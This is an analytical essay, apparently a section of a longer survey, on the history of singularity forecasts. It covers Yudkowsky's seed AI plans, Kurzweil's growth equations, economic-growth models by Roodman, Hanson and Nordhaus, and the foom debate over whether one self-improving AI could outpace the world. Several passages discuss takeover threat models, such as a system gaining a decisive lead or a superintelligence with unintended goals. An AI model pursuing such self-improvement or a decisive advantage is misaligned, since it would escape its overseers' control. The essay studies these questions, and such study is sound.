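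In Yudkowsky's defence, he was 21 in January 2001, the Institute had labelled the estimate a guess, and he has since disowned nearly everything he wrote in those years. Garfinkel objects that Yudkowsky's writing about his early mistakes mainly explains why he took so long to worry about misaligned AI, and does not address failed forecasts like this one. The reasons behind the forecast matter more for the seed AI argument than the date, which Yudkowsky moved forward largely because he trusted an untested design. In 2005 he still thought a very small team could succeed, now using a deeper theory meant to replace the one from 2002.

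The failure counts against the claim that a few brilliant programmers with modest computers could build the first general intelligence. The project never built one, so its failure is not evidence about what would happen afterward.

While his 2002 theory was still awaiting publication in a book, Yudkowsky wrote on his website that he no longer considered it useful for building an AI from scratch, though he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved. He called everything he had produced up to 2002 completely obsolete. For years after the project was abandoned, LessWrong's entry on seed AI still listed the Singularity Institute among the organisations trying to build one. An editor eventually marked the entry as out of date.

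The systems that did become general were language models, which are neural networks trained mainly to predict text on a very large scale. In 2002 he had dismissed neural networks as standalone tools that can learn many tasks but are no substitute for a complete mind. He may still have been right that intelligence takes a great deal of internal complexity, but training has produced that complexity without anyone designing it part by part.

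### From building to warning

Yudkowsky was already working on the AI's goals when he made the forecast. In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) described a design for a benevolent AI. At the time he regarded benevolence as a manageable part of the engineering, but over the following years it became the main problem. He turned to a formal theory of how a mind could reliably modify itself, including the part that does the modifying, because a seed AI with slightly wrong goals might keep them permanently.

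He also stopped wanting others to have the technology. The 1999 plan had called for volunteers around the world to develop the core of an AI in public. In his Scientific American interview with John Horgan, he instead imagined a Manhattan Project on an island, where well-paid researchers could work on general AI without their publications hastening the end of the world. He saw roughly no hope of this. By 2022, according to Garfinkel, he was saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. On the Bankless podcast the next year, in *Full Transcript*, he said that some of the vast sums then going into AI would probably accomplish something. He now described a danger from large companies, whereas in 2001 he had expected a small team to succeed first.

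In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which keeps much of the argument from 2002. They still hold that human intelligence is nowhere near a ceiling and that machines have large advantages, such as chips that switch far faster than neurons fire. They also still think that AI could help build better AI, in a chain that ends in superintelligence, and that nobody knows how capable an AI has to be to start the chain.

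Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about modern AI, which they describe as something companies grow rather than craft, because even its makers cannot read a trained network like a program. The seed AI of 2001 was supposed to have code that both the machine and its makers understood, and Yudkowsky relied on that understanding for both self-improvement and control. In their book, the lack of it is a main reason to expect that a superintelligence would have goals its makers never intended.

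The book's central claim covers any superintelligence that people build with methods like today's. On this view, a gradual route through larger models and more human research would be as deadly as a program that rewrote itself over a weekend. The warning therefore depends on neither a hard takeoff nor a seed AI.

Yudkowsky's view of regulation has changed just as much. In 1999 he planned to move the project to Australia or China if American laws got in its way. He and Soares now want an international treaty that would stop the development of superintelligence everywhere and require monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024.

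## The argument from accelerating technological change, 2001–2024

Ray Kurzweil predicted a singularity without relying on a seed AI. He argued that because computing had become cheaper along a regular curve for a century, a forecaster could extend the curve to the date when a cheap computer would match a human brain, whoever wrote the software. His argument mainly concerns whether technological gains can continue and how fast they will come. It also conflicts with the claim that software will become superintelligent before anything else does, because Kurzweil expected people to become superintelligent together with their machines.

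### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) begins with the feedback loop that Sullivan saw in chip design, in which each stage of technology provides tools for making the next. Kurzweil found the same loop in all technology, and in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) he expected progress to keep accelerating once technology fully controlled its own development. Spending creates another loop, because people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more useful.

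Kurzweil accepted that progress with any one method levels off in an S-curve. He thought engineers switch to a new method when the old one nears its limit, so the S-curves join into one continuing rise. Computing had passed through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before it reached integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

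Critics compare such growth to that of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that technology draws on its own growing stock of tools and on the variety of its surroundings, and that computing would not approach its physical limits during this century. His reply explains why growth might continue, but it doesn't answer Solomonoff's worry that nobody can count on technologies not yet discovered. Airliners, for example, got faster when they switched from propellers to jets, but their speed has hardly increased since the 1960s.

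His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To explain this, he used two quantities, the computing power V that a fixed sum buys and the world's knowledge W of how to build computers:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

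Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, which is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Moravec had assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, which makes computing power infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil deliberately chose the more cautious assumption, but it could not explain why the doubling times had shrunk.

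He therefore added the total spending on computing, N, and assumed that it grows exponentially at its own rate g. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, so with k for the combined constants,

dW/dt = k·exp(gt)·W

W(t) = W₀·exp[(k/g)(exp(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. If spending doubles every ten years, so does the growth rate of knowledge, and a doubling time of two years shrinks to one year after a decade and to six months after two decades. Kurzweil's equations imply the double exponential he claimed, but the solution he printed is slightly different and contains a mistake. It simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows faster than any ordinary exponential but much more slowly than a double exponential.

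The acceleration in this model comes entirely from the growing budget. If spending levelled off, computing would return to a constant doubling time, no matter how intelligent the computers had become. The model also doesn't contain a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil himself wrote that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and that progress would look like a rupture only to people with today's limited minds.

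### Two dates and a merger

Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that perform 200 calculations per second apiece. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and enough to match ten billion brains around 2049. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he made his two best-known predictions: that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing well enough for judges to take it for a person, and that the singularity would come in 2045.

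Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on how much computing power money would buy. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which was by then his estimate for all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines added in one year would have a billion times the power of all human brains. He judged that a change of this size would transform human life. Nothing special happens in his equations at that date. If he had chosen a ratio of a million instead, his 2001 curve would have put the singularity about seven years earlier.

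*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's claims that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do" and that by 2045 people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates, the law of accelerating returns and the prediction of a merger. When he promoted the book, however, he spoke of a millionfold increase by 2045, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

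Kurzweil's singularity needs no seed AI because he expected humans to merge with machines. He thought researchers would learn the brain's methods by scanning it, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and then copy those methods into machines. People would add more and more machine intelligence to their own brains. Kurzweil did expect recursive self-improvement after that. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times faster and more intelligent than today's, who would use their abilities to become more intelligent still. Once they were a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour. But ordinary progress would produce these scientists, and he still counted them as part of human civilisation.

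### How the computing forecasts turned out

Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that by the second decade of the century computers would read documents and model what they had read. Language models began to do this well around the end of that decade, and the models of 2026 make his 2029 date for human-level AI look much less daring than it once did.

The curve behind Kurzweil's dates has held up less well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading graphics card of late 2022, cost $1,599, or about $950 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations per second and several times 10¹⁴ at the low precision that neural networks tolerate. Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023, which is between 30 and 240 times what the card provides, depending on which figure one uses. On his curve, price-performance would by then be doubling every eleven months, but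 doubling times had grown longer again. The research group Epoch AI found in 2022 that the price-performance of graphics processors had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

AI advanced quickly, largely because companies spent far more on it. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, much faster than chips improved. Kurzweil had included rising budgets in his equations, so this growth partly supports his argument. But the trend is hard to sustain, because spending cannot keep growing faster than the economy indefinitely.

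In January 2001 he also forecast that the next 25 years would bring as much progress as a century at the 2001 rate. Those 25 years are now over. Progress has no agreed unit, but economists' nearest equivalent is productivity, and American productivity has grown no faster since 2001 than its average over the previous half-century. Computing and AI may well have made a century's progress by the standards of 2001, but the economy as a whole did not.

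### Milestones, inventions and the complexity brake

Kurzweil wanted his law to cover far more than computers. A chart in his 2005 book combines fifteen lists of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, and plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. On logarithmic scales, the points fall near a straight line, and the gaps between events shrink towards zero at the present.

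Theodore Modis, a physicist who had assembled many of the lists, objected that the choice of milestones was subjective. The chart's design adds to the problem, because an event of 100 years ago cannot be followed by a gap of more than 100 years, so the gaps have to shrink towards the present whatever the pace of history. People also remember recent events in more detail. A careful historian in 1900 could have drawn a similar chart with the gaps shrinking towards 1900. Kurzweil took the agreement of fifteen lists as support, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and would have shared the same bias.

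Modis also argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for long. He preferred the logistic curve, an S-curve that looks exponential until it nears a ceiling. Once a process has reached the "knee", where growth seems to shoot upwards, he expected it to grow only about a hundredfold more. His examples were world population and American oil production, both of which had once seemed to grow exponentially. Oil was a poor choice, because production peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, but then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and by 2018 output had passed the old peak. A new method had started a new S-curve, much as Kurzweil would have predicted, though only after nearly half a century. The ceiling is also the most important number in a logistic forecast, and early data contain very little information about it, so forecasters have to guess it.

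*Appendix L*, from a book by the historian Michael Bess, objects that Kurzweil's doublings of progress lead to absurdity if taken literally. They start with a century's worth of achievement in twenty years, then in fourteen, then in seven. This is a good objection to continuing the series forever, but a weaker one to continuing it for a few more rounds, which might be enough for superintelligence.

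Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons laboratory, tried in 2005 to measure innovation directly. He took more than 7,000 important innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then fell. He calculated that by 2024 it would reach the level of the Dark Ages.

The peak depends on dividing by population. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could have fallen by three quarters without reducing the yearly total. An intelligence explosion depends on that total and on how it changes with more or better researchers. The history's editors also had to decide which inventions were important, and there had been less time for the importance of recent ones to become clear. Still, Huebner's result fits other evidence that research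 is getting harder, and it supports Hanson's earlier doubt that progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers.

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known reply to Kurzweil, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because a singularity also requires software as capable as a human mind, and writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of how the mind works. They did not expect this understanding to grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake" and thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

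Kurzweil answered that the brain cannot be as complicated as his critics feared. The human genome contains the plan for the brain, yet compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many ordinary programs. The plan must therefore repeat simple patterns many times. He also denied that software improves slowly. Computers solved one planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with faster processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

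A short plan can still be very hard to discover, and what holds for one planning problem does not necessarily apply to a whole mind. But the complexity brake did not stop AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected, because training supplied the complexity without anyone having to understand the mind first. The essential code for training a simple language model fits in a few hundred lines. Kurzweil was right that a compact recipe could produce general abilities, but wrong to expect that engineers would get it by scanning brains.

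### Twelve thousand years of world output

Accelerating growth is easier to find in economic history than in lists of inventions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population data and found that it gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. They evidently chose the day as a joke. When that date passed, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

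Their equation, with y for the size of the population, is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is then s·y^B. Moravec studied this kind of equation, so any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date. Population followed this pattern well for a long time. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* found faster-than-exponential growth from year 0 until 1970, when the yearly increase peaked at 2.1 per cent. But *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) dates the start of a continuous slowdown to about 1963, so the equation began to fail within a few years of its publication.

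David Roodman, an economist at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, fitted a version of the equation to the world's total economic output. His data, which *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) describes for general readers, run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period, annual output rises from $1.6 billion (4 million people times $400 each) to about $74 trillion. Earlier writers had mostly fitted smooth curves, but Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect all later output. He hoped that this would allow the model to reach infinite output without making that inevitable.

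*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means each doubling of output takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. In projections from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might explode or collapse. He did not believe that output would become infinite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, his simulated economy took off and then crashed.

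The acceleration comes from technology, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles the output, and doubling the technology as well doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows from two units to six, and output rises to 36. Standard growth models avoid this runaway growth by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates set outside the model, so they don't explain why growth is steady.

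Recent growth, however, has been much slower than Roodman's equation implies. Without the random shocks, the time left until infinity is 1/(B × the current growth rate). To reach infinity in 2047, the world economy would have needed to grow by about 6.5 per cent in 2019, but it grew by only about 3.6 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period. This slower rate moves the date to about 2069. Growth since 2022 has been a little over 3 per cent a year, which puts infinity in the early 2080s, more than fifty years away and further off than it was in 2019.

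Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a plausible reason why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. From the late nineteenth century, richer families had fewer children, which broke the link between output and population. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. AI could restore the link if companies used their profits to run more AI researchers, as Solomonoff assumed in 1985. If so, the historical acceleration suggests what might happen once AI can do the research, but not when such AI will arrive.

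### Smooth acceleration or separate eras

In a 2000 paper, Hanson modeled much the same history as a sequence of exponential eras with fairly abrupt changes between them. In his fit, world output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and was approaching a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each era was between 100 and 250 times faster than in the last. Another change of the same size would make output double every nine to sixteen days, or every one to two months if the estimate starts from the slower growth that the world economy has actually had.

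Hanson concluded only that the data "weakly" suggest a new era within the next century, which seems about right for a pattern with two transitions. Output grew a few hundredfold in each earlier era. It grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, so a change might be due after one or two more doublings. Two years earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he had used a different model, based on the supply of investment capital, and expected fast growth to begin in about 150 years.

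Roodman's test gives some support to separate eras. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the earlier ones to the data, while all four since 1990 were unusually low. If the smooth model were correct, high and low results would not cluster like this. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* questioned whether growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy, which would require B to equal 1. Roodman replied that any B above zero leads to infinity. This is correct, but it assumes a smooth curve, which the critics doubted. Most of the early data are educated guesses, and *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit to accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous.

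If acceleration is smooth, the steady growth of recent decades is evidence that it has stalled. But if history comes in eras, steady growth is normal for the middle or end of an era and does not help predict the next change.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that computers were already pushing the economy towards a singularity. He accepted that the cost of computing had fallen by an average of 53 per cent a year since 1940, but denied that this must speed up overall growth, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and digital output cannot replace goods such as food.

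Growth in his model depends on how easily producers can replace labour with "information capital", such as computers and software, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, cheap computing takes a shrinking share of spending, and scarce labour holds back growth. If it is above 1, computing takes a growing share until the economy consists almost entirely of computers producing more computers. Nordhaus simulated an elasticity of 1.25 with information capital improving by 10 per cent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, and wages also soared, even though labour's share of income fell towards zero. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model* that the pace of innovation never changes in this model. Growth accelerates because steadily improving capital takes over production, and the result is again a double exponential that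 never reaches infinity.

Nordhaus worked out which signs should appear as an economy approaches a singularity, and looked for them in American data. A revision, Nordhaus (2017), dropped some tests and added others.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | The share fell slightly, which slowed growth by up to 0.1% a year | Failed | 2015 |
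| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed | Both |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passed | Both |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | They fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Failed | 2015 |
| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | It grew more slowly than output in every period since 1960 | Failed | Both |
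| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Intellectual property products rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but computers' share fell after 1990 | Passed | Both |
| Wages grow faster | Their growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–13 | Failed | 2015 |
| The elasticity between labour and capital is above 1 | It was too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous | 2017 |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology, which would reveal gains that the statistics miss | It did not, in most industries | Failed | 2017 |

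The 2015 version had two passes and five failures, and the 2017 version had two weak passes, three failures and one ambiguous result. Even the passes suggested that a singularity was many decades away. Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year, which happened in his simulation when capital's share of income reached 80 per cent. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would reach that level in about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. The final version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in a leading economics journal.

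Later figures change these findings only a little. Labour's share of income in American businesses outside farming fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, leaving about 46 per cent for capital. Extending Nordhaus's trend from there still gives a date near 2100. Labour productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent in 2024, which is fast by recent standards but ordinary for the 1950s and 1960s.

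A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, thought that Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and on strong opinions about what technological change would look like. All his signs also appear only after computers have spread through the whole economy, so an AI company could automate its own research while the national statistics hardly moved. The tests are therefore good evidence that no gradual economic takeoff was under way by 2015, but weak evidence about an intelligence explosion that starts inside a laboratory.

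### Why a trend cannot settle the question

The price of computing measures an input to AI, not its intelligence. If an estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the price trend gives the date when equivalent hardware becomes affordable, but not when the software will exist. Kurzweil noted that large errors in the estimate shift the hardware date by only a few years, which is true when prices halve every year. If they halve every two and a half years, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by eight years, and a factor of a thousand shifts it by 25.

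Trends in output are more useful as evidence against the claim that explosive growth is impossible in principle. Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and ordinary economic theory can explain why. But these trends predict jumps poorly. An economist in 1700 with perfect records could have fitted Roodman's equation and still given the economy only about a 5 per cent chance of growing as large as it was in 1820. Steady growth now likewise does not rule out a later jump.

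Both kinds of trend also cover a period in which human brains hardly changed, as Yudkowsky pointed out. The curves could therefore look the same whether doubling researchers' intelligence would speed up progress tenfold or barely at all.

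## The dispute over a sudden jump by a single system, 2008–2021

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias about how abruptly AI would overtake people, and whether one project could surpass the rest of the world. Such a sudden takeoff was nicknamed "foom". Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later published the posts, with some of the comments, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

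Hanson extrapolated from earlier eras of economic growth and thought the world economy might come to double every month or two. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI that thought millions of times faster than people and rewrote its own code should be limited to that pace.

The dispute is mainly about whether the rounds of improvement come fast enough to look like a sudden jump, and partly about whether the gains can be repeated. Whether the jump happens inside one project is a separate question, because a whole economy of AI systems could produce a singularity with no single system in the lead. But that question matters a great deal for safety, because if one system gets far ahead of everyone within days, its goals may decide what happens to the world.

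### Insights or accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky started from his earlier distinction between an improver and the material it works on. A product of evolution has only rarely changed how evolution itself works, as sex did, and he thought evolution sped up afterwards. Writing and science similarly changed how people think, but left the brain as it was. An AI that could redesign itself would constantly change how it makes improvements.

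He expected the decisive changes to come from insights, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Programmers with a few insights into how minds work could pull well ahead of programmers without them. Once their AI could do AI theory, it would have insights of its own and could immediately use them to improve itself.

Hanson replied that very many insights are probably small in scope and very few are large. He thought a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning a huge stock of knowledge and skills, and that a clever overall design adds much less. For this reason he admired Cyc, Lenat's database of everyday knowledge. Many people and firms produce content, sell it to each other and copy it, so he expected them to advance more or less together.

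Suppose a project makes 1 per cent of the world's improvements in AI. If it keeps these secret but still uses everyone else's, it leads its rivals by that 1 per cent. If it cuts itself off completely, it has to become 99 times as productive just to keep up with them. For one system to advance faster than the rest of the world, its improvements have to add up to more than everyone else's combined.

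### Engelbart's mouse and the chimpanzees

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a firm seeking money to develop a set of tools that each help improve the others. The firm plans to keep the tools to itself until it can undercut most industries and "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate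 in a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison to Engelbart astonishing. A mouse makes a computer easier to use, but the brain that does the inventing stays the same, so little of the gain goes into the next invention. He thought a bigger prefrontal cortex was a better comparison for a self-improving AI. He seems right about Engelbart, but his argument explains only why one feedback loop was weak and gives no example of a strong one.

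Yudkowsky's best example was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet chimpanzees have no part in human technology. He wrote a dialogue, set before any of this had happened, in which a sceptic insists that chimpanzees will be 95 per cent as good as hominids at trading ideas. Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another in the human line. Apes that became better at understanding each other might have developed language, language might have led to politics, and politics would have favoured the clever.

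Hanson answered that species cannot easily exchange useful genes, so a better brain could spread only as its owners multiplied and displaced others. Human inventions also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited the advantage of whoever has them first. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching the other AIs. Yudkowsky pointed out that a person cannot install an improved brain algorithm. This explains why people would fall behind AIs in general, but not why one AI would leave the others behind. Hanson said he was still waiting for that argument.

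Hanson also compared Yudkowsky's theory with the historical record. If changes to the thinking process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three accelerations look similar in size. Yudkowsky had linked the farming and industrial accelerations to writing and science. Hanson thought farming had more plausibly caused writing than the reverse, since few early farmers could write and their writing did little to help farming. Yudkowsky agreed that farming was a turning point, but thought it mattered because of what followed, including written records and people who could spend their lives on one subject. The data can't settle the dispute, because each era brought many changes at once and the figures for the first humans are very poor.

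Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, gave the most definite account of how a project might keep its lead. In his example, a project learns to run copies of human brains on computers for less than it costs to hire researchers. Let s be the researcher-years already spent on improving the software, h the project's stock of hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

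ds/dt = h·e(s)

If e rises in proportion to s, the research grows exponentially, and with ten times the hardware it doubles ten times as often. If e rises faster than s, growth is super-exponential. A government could therefore start a burst of progress by giving the project a large share of the country's computers.

Hanson objected that a profitable product does not by itself make a firm better at improving that product. A firm that uses an emulated researcher for its own work gives up the income from renting it out, and rivals can raise money for research too. Shulman replied that the first project gets much more research for its money because only it knows how to run researchers so cheaply. This is correct while the secret lasts, so the outcome again depends on how quickly knowledge leaks.

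The two sides also disagreed about method. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had used for decades to study innovation and growth. Yudkowsky thought comparison with past cases works well for predicting this year's Christmas shopping from last year's, but badly for something as new as a self-improving AI. He cited a warning by the economist Robert Lucas that a statistical pattern can fail when the behaviour behind it changes. This warning is a good reason to distrust Hanson's doubling times, but it doesn't support Yudkowsky's own theory, which nobody had tested.

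### Returns on reinvested thinking

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Between that debate and Hanson's post, Yudkowsky tried in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to turn the dispute into a question researchers could study. He asked how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

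The Chicago reactor of 1942, which he had used to illustrate delays, also illustrates a threshold. The physicists built the pile in layers of uranium and graphite, then drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps. After each step the radiation rose and levelled off, until the last step raised the average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron above 1 and the radiation kept climbing. Someone who extrapolated from the early readings would have wrongly expected it to level off again.

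Yudkowsky noted two differences between the reactor and an AI. Uranium atoms are all alike, whereas an AI has to find a new improvement each time. On the other hand, an AI would look for ways around an obstacle, which uranium does not do when a rod is inserted. He expected any particular AI either to get stuck unless it had outside help or to enter an intelligence explosion, with only a narrow range in between.

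Extra hardware could carry a system across that range. Yudkowsky gave the example of an innovation that costs $1 million and improves all of a company's processes by 1 per cent. It is a terrible investment for a company worth $10 million and a great one for a company worth $1 billion. In the same way, a better algorithm is more useful to an AI that runs on more computers. He admitted he could not estimate how likely this route was.

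### What he drew from brains and chess

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was the growth of hominid brains. If each step in intelligence took exponentially more effort than the last, evolution should have slowed as brains improved. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans.

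He supported this with a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation raises the average number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, it has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the population. In a population of N, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance would fall to 0.6 per cent and the time would rise to 8,750 generations. Sharply falling returns would therefore have brought the evolution of intelligence almost to a halt, and the fossils show no sign of that.

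He also argued from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If better brain design had merely allowed the same thinking with fewer cells, brains could have shrunk. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the better designs must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists know a similar effect from lighting. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

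All this evidence comes from a single lineage, and it measures reproductive success rather than cognitive ability. A slightly cleverer hominid may have won many more mates, so a small mental gain could have had a large effect on reproduction. Selection for intelligence probably also became stronger over time, which would make progress look steadier than the returns were. Part of the human advantage may come from language, which lets knowledge accumulate, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky discussed each of these problems. He answered the last by arguing that humans are unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from fossils.

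Chess programs gave mixed evidence. As computing power grows exponentially, the number of moves a given program can look ahead grows only linearly, and so, roughly, does its rating. This looks like the diminishing returns that would make an intelligence explosion die out. But better algorithms brought large gains. Yudkowsky gave Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 and Deep Rybka 3, a later program on a desktop computer, a rating of 3,202. With a gap of that size, the stronger player should score about 95 per cent of the points.

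He also wrote that Rybka needed only a fifth as many operations per second, but the comparison is unsound. His figure for Deep Blue leaves out its 480 special chess chips, and his figure for the desktop computer appears to be its clock speed. Rybka did examine far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue, so the gain from software was real. But people made those improvements, and chess programs have never designed their successors. The example therefore shows that better algorithms existed, but it does not show that a program could have found them.

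To advance faster than the rest of the world, a system would also have to outthink it. Seven billion human brains might together perform around 10²⁶ operations per second, far more than any computer of 2013. Yudkowsky thought this figure greatly overstated the competition, because few people work on AI, and those who do must sleep, spend years in education and explain their ideas in words. He cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet, even though the team played far better than its members would have individually. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the example considerably.

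### When one system would win

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky also answered Hanson's question about barriers more fully. He described two extreme cases, which differ in several ways that need not occur together.

| | One system pulls ahead | Many systems advance together |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange them |
| Research | Secret | Published or sold |
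| Leading projects | Few | Many |
| Main source of an AI's improvements | Its own work | The whole economy of AIs |
| A lead of a few days | Grows into a decisive advantage | Stays small |

Very high returns would produce a single winner regardless of other conditions. If some trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would find it in that time. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner mostly because he expected returns that large, so his evidence about brains had to support this conclusion too. He conceded, however, that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared ideas, and this moved him "significantly" towards thinking that Hanson's picture was possible.

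### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, published *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that became the standard case against a sudden jump. He expected a slow takeoff, by which he meant that AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. The world would start to change sooner than in a fast takeoff, so "slow" did not mean that powerful AI would arrive late.

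In 2008 Yudkowsky had joked that any sufficiently slow foom is "indistinguishable from an investment opportunity". Christiano takes this idea seriously. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. Even that one will be worth a lot of money, so companies will build and use it. When the excellent one arrives, weaker systems will already have sped up progress in the rest of the world, so its advantage will be smaller.

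Christiano explained the gap between chimpanzees and humans differently from Hanson. He argued that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they were much worse at it than brains like theirs could have been. When selection began to favour the relevant abilities in human ancestors, those abilities improved rapidly because many easy gains were left. AI companies constantly select for useful abilities, which should leave fewer easy gains for one project to find at once. The argument is weaker for abilities that nobody is measuring or trying to improve.

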